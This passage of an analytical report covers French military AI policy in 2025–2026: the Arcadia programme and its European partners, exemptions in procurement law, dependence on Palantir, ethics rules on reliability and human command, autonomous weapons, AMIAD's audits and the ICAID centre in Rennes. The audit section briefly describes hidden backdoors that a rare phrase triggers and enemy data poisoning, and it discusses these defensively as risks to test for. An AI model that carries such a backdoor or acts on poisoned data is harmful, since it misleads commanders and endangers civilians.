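France also wanted European money and partners. In the summer of 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to examine a shared European system, starting from Arcadia and comparable German products (The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September the German side looked less willing. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Politico report on internal German government notes. According to the notes, German officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They insisted that Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own platform, but accepted that the two would have to share information.

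The EU refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. According to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026), the successful projects each included about ten companies from several countries, while Arcadia, led by Mistral, Thales and Safran, looked too French. The refusal applies "for now", and a partner such as Systematic might help a second attempt. But each foreign partner would want a share of the work and some say over the design, so France would have to give up part of the control it started Arcadia to get.

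### Defence AI as an essential security interest

During her visit to Bruz on 19 June 2026, Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest of France, a status that could let the ministry buy directly from a supplier it trusts. EU law normally requires governments to advertise large contracts and treat bidders from all member states equally. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state depart from those rules where necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms.

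The ministry believes ordinary procedures make it hard to combine speed, the latest technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin said the change would cut delays from months to weeks where necessary and bring in start-ups sooner (Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). AMIAD has to carry it out through new purchasing arrangements, which gives the agency more influence over how the whole ministry buys military AI than its founding texts did.

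The ministry could plausibly award a contract within weeks, as promised, but connecting a product to secret data, testing it and training its users would take as long as before. Those steps delayed earlier projects at least as much as contracting did. The EU's Court of Justice also reads the legal exception narrowly and expects a government to show that a particular purchase requires it, so a minister's general declaration will not defeat every challenge from an excluded company. Without open competition, the ministry loses one of its checks on price, so it matters more that AMIAD's own engineers can judge an offer.

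The ministry defines defence AI for this purpose as AI integrated into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Proteus and Pendragon clearly fit. GenIAl.intradef and software for drafting arms contracts do not, although both are part of AMIAD's work. Arcadia's kill web would qualify, but its planning and document tools are less certain to. Vautrin described a broader scope in the same announcement, calling the decision crucial for cyber security, intelligence, the conduct of operations and the preparation of forces. A strict reading of the definition would exclude some of that, but a loose one would be easier to challenge because the treaty exception does not cover goods without a specifically military purpose.

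### How far France can avoid American software

The chief of the defence staff has argued for French software on the grounds that France cannot rely on either China or the United States to control data, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). The argument is stronger for command software than for most products, because the program that combines reports also determines what a general sees and which targets come first. A foreign supplier might withdraw support in a crisis, by choice or on its government's orders. Even without a crisis, an army that cannot inspect or change such software has to fight in the way the supplier intended.

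But Palantir's software exists and NATO staff are using it. Justel conceded that European partners told him they had chosen Maven because they had no alternative. French units under NATO command will have to exchange data with Maven whatever happens to Arcadia, and Palantir has said it would welcome a connection between the two. Soldiers would bear the consequences if a French system arrived late or worked less well. The ministry's preference for Mistral's language models similarly means giving up any lead that OpenAI or Anthropic has.

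Replacing a supplier can take a long time, as it did at the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, which is outside the defence ministry. In June 2026 the DGSI announced that it would replace Palantir with ChapsVision's ArgonOS, six months after renewing Palantir's contract, The Next Web reports. A Bloomberg analyst valued the new contract at $100 million or more, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026). The DGSI evidently still thought it needed Palantir when it renewed in 2025. Germany's domestic intelligence agency also chose ChapsVision, so a French product can win abroad when the customer runs it itself.

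RSIS concludes that France may achieve autonomy in operations but is unlikely to become technologically independent, partly because its AI still runs on American processors. The prospects are better for software than for chips, because France has companies that can write it and models on the ministry's own machines keep working if a supplier withdraws. But the forces will have no French equivalent of Maven in service until at least the end of 2027.

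## Reliability and human command, 2025 to 2026

In French policy, trusted defence AI has to work reliably in the conditions where the forces use it, and a human commander has to remain answerable for its use. AMIAD does not set the rules on either point. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2025 that his agency supplies the technical means to apply the ministry's AI ethics but does not write them. Its engineers work out questions of use and command with the forces. On international regulation, it gives expert advice and leaves the negotiating to others.

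### Who sets the rules

The ethical guidance comes from the defence ethics committee. The minister appoints its 18 members, and its chairman is Bernard Pêcheur, an honorary section president at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The committee's opinion on the forces' use of AI, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, is undated. A Senate report published in July 2026, *Rapport d’information sur les drones, la lutte anti-drones* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc), dates it to 14 January 2025, two weeks before Rondepierre's hearing.

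The committee judges reliability by three criteria. A system's results must match the purpose it was designed for. Its makers must document its data and methods well enough for users to understand how it reached a result. It must also handle enemy attack, misuse and data unlike its training data, or at least fail in a controlled way. The committee applies these criteria to each defined use, so a model that has passed its tests for one task must still pass them for the next.

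The EU's AI Act of June 2024 excludes AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes, on the grounds that national security belongs to the member states and that international law governs war. Catherine Rimbert, a deputy, told the hearing that EU rules banned autonomous drones able to find and target people. Rondepierre replied, subject to checking, that defence had an exemption, and he was right about the AI Act. It is less clear whether the exemption covers administrative software, which resembles civilian products. The committee feared that civilian rules might enter the ministry through such software and later hamper operations. Because of the exemption, no outside authority checks French military AI under the Act, so the ministry's own reviews matter more.

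Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. France carries out this review during a weapon's preparation, development and service, and repeats it when a modification changes the weapon's functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier finding. The committee considers that AI is not itself a weapon, so no AI technology is illegal as such, but some uses could be illegal if the forces could not limit the effects. It wants a review from start to finish wherever AI helps to identify or classify targets or to open fire.

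Rondepierre thinks the review can stay as it is, but that AI changes the kind of evidence the ministry has to produce. Updates are a likely difficulty because a retrained model can keep the same function and still make different mistakes, so a rule based on changes of function might miss the update. The committee's first recommendation is to adapt the review to AI, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough.

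### The weapons France renounces

France renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons. Le Gleut and colleagues define these as weapons that could identify, select and attack a target without human supervision and outside any chain of command. Such weapons could also change their behaviour or goals beyond their original programming. France holds that nobody could guarantee such a weapon would respect humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

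France accepts lethal weapons "integrating autonomy", known by the French abbreviation SALIA. People set the mission's goals, the rules of engagement, and where, when and under what conditions the system may act. France calls its standard "appropriate human control" and considers it more workable than the "meaningful human control" often discussed in international talks.

France gives up little by this renunciation, since few generals would want a weapon that no one could command. The difficult cases are all among the permitted weapons, which range from missiles that follow their target after launch to drones that might search an area and choose what to hit. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) notes that autonomy already exists at every stage from observation to strike. No treaty banned autonomous weapons as such when the senators reported, and a UN conference from 16 to 20 November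 2026 was devoted to regulating them. France therefore largely decides for itself how much autonomy to permit.

### The drone with a jammed radio link

Rondepierre gave the deputies the example of an armed drone that may lose its radio link to enemy jamming before it strikes. A commander can either approve each strike or set in advance the conditions under which the drone may fire. Rondepierre said the choice between the two was not his to make.

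For a person to approve each strike, a link must carry images to the operator and the order back to the drone before the target moves. If the link fails, the drone must hold its fire, because otherwise it could strike without approval. Responsibility is easy to assign because a particular person saw the target and agreed to the strike. But approval can become a formality. Catherine Hervieu, another deputy, told the hearing that Israeli operators reportedly looked only very briefly at targets suggested by AI before ordering strikes. Rondepierre declined to comment on that case. He said humans could no longer keep up if the time between observing and acting shrank towards zero, but that people decide whether this happens when they design and use the tools.

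If the commander fixes the conditions in advance, the drone can carry on through the jamming. The order has to state where, when and against what the drone may fire. The drone has to determine its position, recognise the permitted targets and hold its fire when the conditions are not met. A record of its sensor data would let investigators check whether it had followed the order. Rondepierre places responsibility with the command, which sets the framework for the drone's use. AMIAD has to give commanders the means to exercise that responsibility, and he told deputies that he would have failed in his mission if it did not.

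A commander can accept this responsibility only if they know how often the drone is likely to be wrong in a particular place. In an invented example, its software recognises 95% of enemy armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. In an area with five armoured vehicles and 200 others, it would on average pick 4.75 correct targets and two wrong ones, so about 30% of its targets would be wrong. With only 20 other vehicles, the share would fall to about 4%. The same software can therefore be tolerable in one area and unacceptable in another, so the commander's choice of area matters as much as the engineers' work.

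Le Gleut and colleagues describe the move to conditions set in advance as a shift from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who sets the limits, supervises the system and can interrupt it. A jammed drone does not fully fit that description, because nobody can interrupt it. The senators also point out that fire-and-forget missiles already work without further orders after launch. The comparison is imperfect because a person normally picks the missile's target, whereas the commander of a searching drone may have approved only a type of target.

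The ethics committee leaves room for both of Rondepierre's options. It says the human decision should depend on the commander's judgment of the context, and recommends systems whose level of automation commanders can adjust. It expects mass attacks to make some automation necessary. It also insists that only humans may accept a risk and that responsibility can never pass to an AI system.

### What the committee asks of builders and soldiers

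The opinion's nine principles and 12 recommendations do not name AMIAD, but several apply to any organisation that builds or tests military AI. The committee wants systems to be evaluated in proportion to their benefits and risks, and the ministry to control the training and test data. It asks for studies of how people use the systems in real conditions, including when equipment is failing. It also wants the ministry to define the responsibilities of everyone involved, from the workers who label the data to the officer who decides.

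Other recommendations are that soldiers should learn to notice when an AI function has degraded and they need to take over, and should keep the skills to fight without it. DeMAIA, which AMIAD showed at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2024, illustrates why. It monitors the pictures from six cameras on the Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. The crew still decides what to do, but may come to rely on the rectangles, stop searching the rest of the picture, and miss whatever the software misses. The committee says commanders must be free to doubt an AI result and decide against it.

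### How AMIAD checks AI

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale hearing that AMIAD audits the outside tools it uses for security and alignment, to know precisely what is inside them. He did not define the terms. A security audit would normally look for hidden functions, data leaks and ways to make a model misbehave. Alignment usually means that a model pursues the aims its users intend and stays within the limits they set.

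Auditors who hold a copy of a model can test it as often as they like on an isolated machine. But they cannot read its billions of parameters as they would read ordinary program code, so "precisely" is too strong. Even a long series of tests could miss a harmful behaviour that only one rare phrase triggers. Le Gleut and colleagues list such backdoors among the risks, along with data poisoning, in which an enemy plants false training examples to distort what a model learns.

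AMIAD has a unit called SANGRIA, short for the French words for security, analysis and management of AI risks, which evaluates algorithms intended for defence systems. According to the Senate report, the agency assesses the whole system that will contain the algorithm, including how people can supervise it or take back control. This is sensible because a mediocre detector may be acceptable if someone checks every result, and even a much better one may be too dangerous if nobody can stop it. The report puts AMIAD's staff at 202 in March 2026, including 29 researchers, but does not give the size of SANGRIA.

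Neither the hearing nor the Senate report describes SANGRIA's tests, its permitted error rates or any evaluation results. Some of this has to stay secret, because an enemy who knew when a target detector failed would exploit it. Rondepierre told deputies he could show them concrete proof of how AMIAD had applied the ethical rules to a particular system if they asked about it. That offer is worth accepting, in closed session if necessary. AMIAD could also publish its general methods without revealing any system's weaknesses, which would give companies and allies a reason to value its power to certify products.

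#### Do engineers know what their systems will do?

Rondepierre also told the deputies that engineers know "very exactly" the effects of the systems they build and can explain them. Le Gleut and colleagues report, by contrast, that AI systems can behave in ways that are harder to anticipate than conventional software and can "hallucinate", which in a language model means producing false statements that sound plausible. Performance can change when conditions differ from those in training, and the cause of an error is not always immediately clear. The senators' finding is about AI in general, and they did not measure the predictability of any French military system.

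Rondepierre's claim is easier to defend for a narrow model that engineers freeze before deployment. They can measure how often it fails in given conditions, even if they cannot explain each failure. A model that keeps adapting in the field may drift from the version they tested, and a language model accepts such varied requests that no test programme can cover them all. His larger point, that the command remains responsible, requires someone to have measured the errors and told the commander about them, but it does not require perfect prediction.

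The Senate report warns about wrong or outdated databases, which can make even good software fail. As an example, it cites sources that attribute the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, during the American strikes of 28 February 2026 to targeting errors by Palantir's Maven. The bombing reportedly killed many civilians. The senators do not judge who was responsible.

By 2026 the agency's account was more cautious than its director's earlier one. An evaluation that covers human supervision and taking back control assumes that the algorithm will sometimes fail. This approach also fits humanitarian law, which applies to the whole attack, including the commander's precautions. Droniou discussed the tension between AI in operations and humanitarian law in his October 2026 interview with Thierry.

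### The Senate's case for more autonomy

The senators want to keep human control but fear that applying it too strictly would leave France behind less scrupulous rivals. They recommend developing increasingly autonomous systems for defensive purposes, particularly against drones, without adding new rules that would slow the technology down. They would not rule out any field of research, but would still regulate use.

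The case is strongest for defence against a swarm, because an operator who had to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. The senators' argument that lethality loses its meaning when machines fight machines is weaker, because an interceptor can mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone and debris can fall on people. "Defensive" is also a loose limit, since software that recognises and tracks targets for defence can often do the same in an attack.

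Some witnesses compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which a treaty bans. The senators reject the comparison because no treaty bans autonomous weapons. But mines were also legal until states agreed to ban them, so current law does not settle whether banning autonomous weapons would be wise.

### ICAID, a centre for common methods

On 12 November 2026 the ministry announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), which it plans to open in Rennes in summer 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports that the centre will work on common methods for evaluating AI and on the conditions for deploying it, and will spread good practice among allies. It will not build AI for the French forces, and AMIAD will continue to develop and deploy systems for them.

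Common methods matter because allied armies increasingly act on the output of one another's software. Two armies might both report that a detector is 95% accurate when one tested it in clear weather and the other in smoke. A shared procedure would help a French commander judge what a German figure meant. Each country could run the procedure on its own secret data, but it would have to tell its partners how its systems fail, which armies are reluctant to do.

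The centre should have at least 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French. Shortly before its founding conference, six allies had shown interest but none had officially committed. EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026) reports that funding was not final either, and that AMIAD's deputy director, Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, was due to present the project.

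France first conceived ICAID as a NATO centre of excellence, which member states fund and staff and NATO accredits. La Lettre reported in *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) that by October Rondepierre and France's military representative to NATO had won British, German and Italian backing despite early American resistance. In *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), La Lettre expected a NATO decision by Christmas. But the alliance had frozen the creation of new centres, and some members, chiefly the United States, wanted fewer of them. By mid-November France was going ahead without waiting for the freeze to end, and hoped to get accreditation later.

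At the conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced that they intend to join the centre, according to the ministry's statement in The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The headline overstates this, since none of the four has formally joined yet. Britain was not among them. The Senate report lists Germany, Italy and Sweden among the countries that share France's position on autonomous weapons, which should make it easier to agree on how to test human control. The participants still have to draft the centre's founding texts, and they plan to formalise their commitments at a meeting in March 2027. The ministry wants the centre to be fully operational during 2027.
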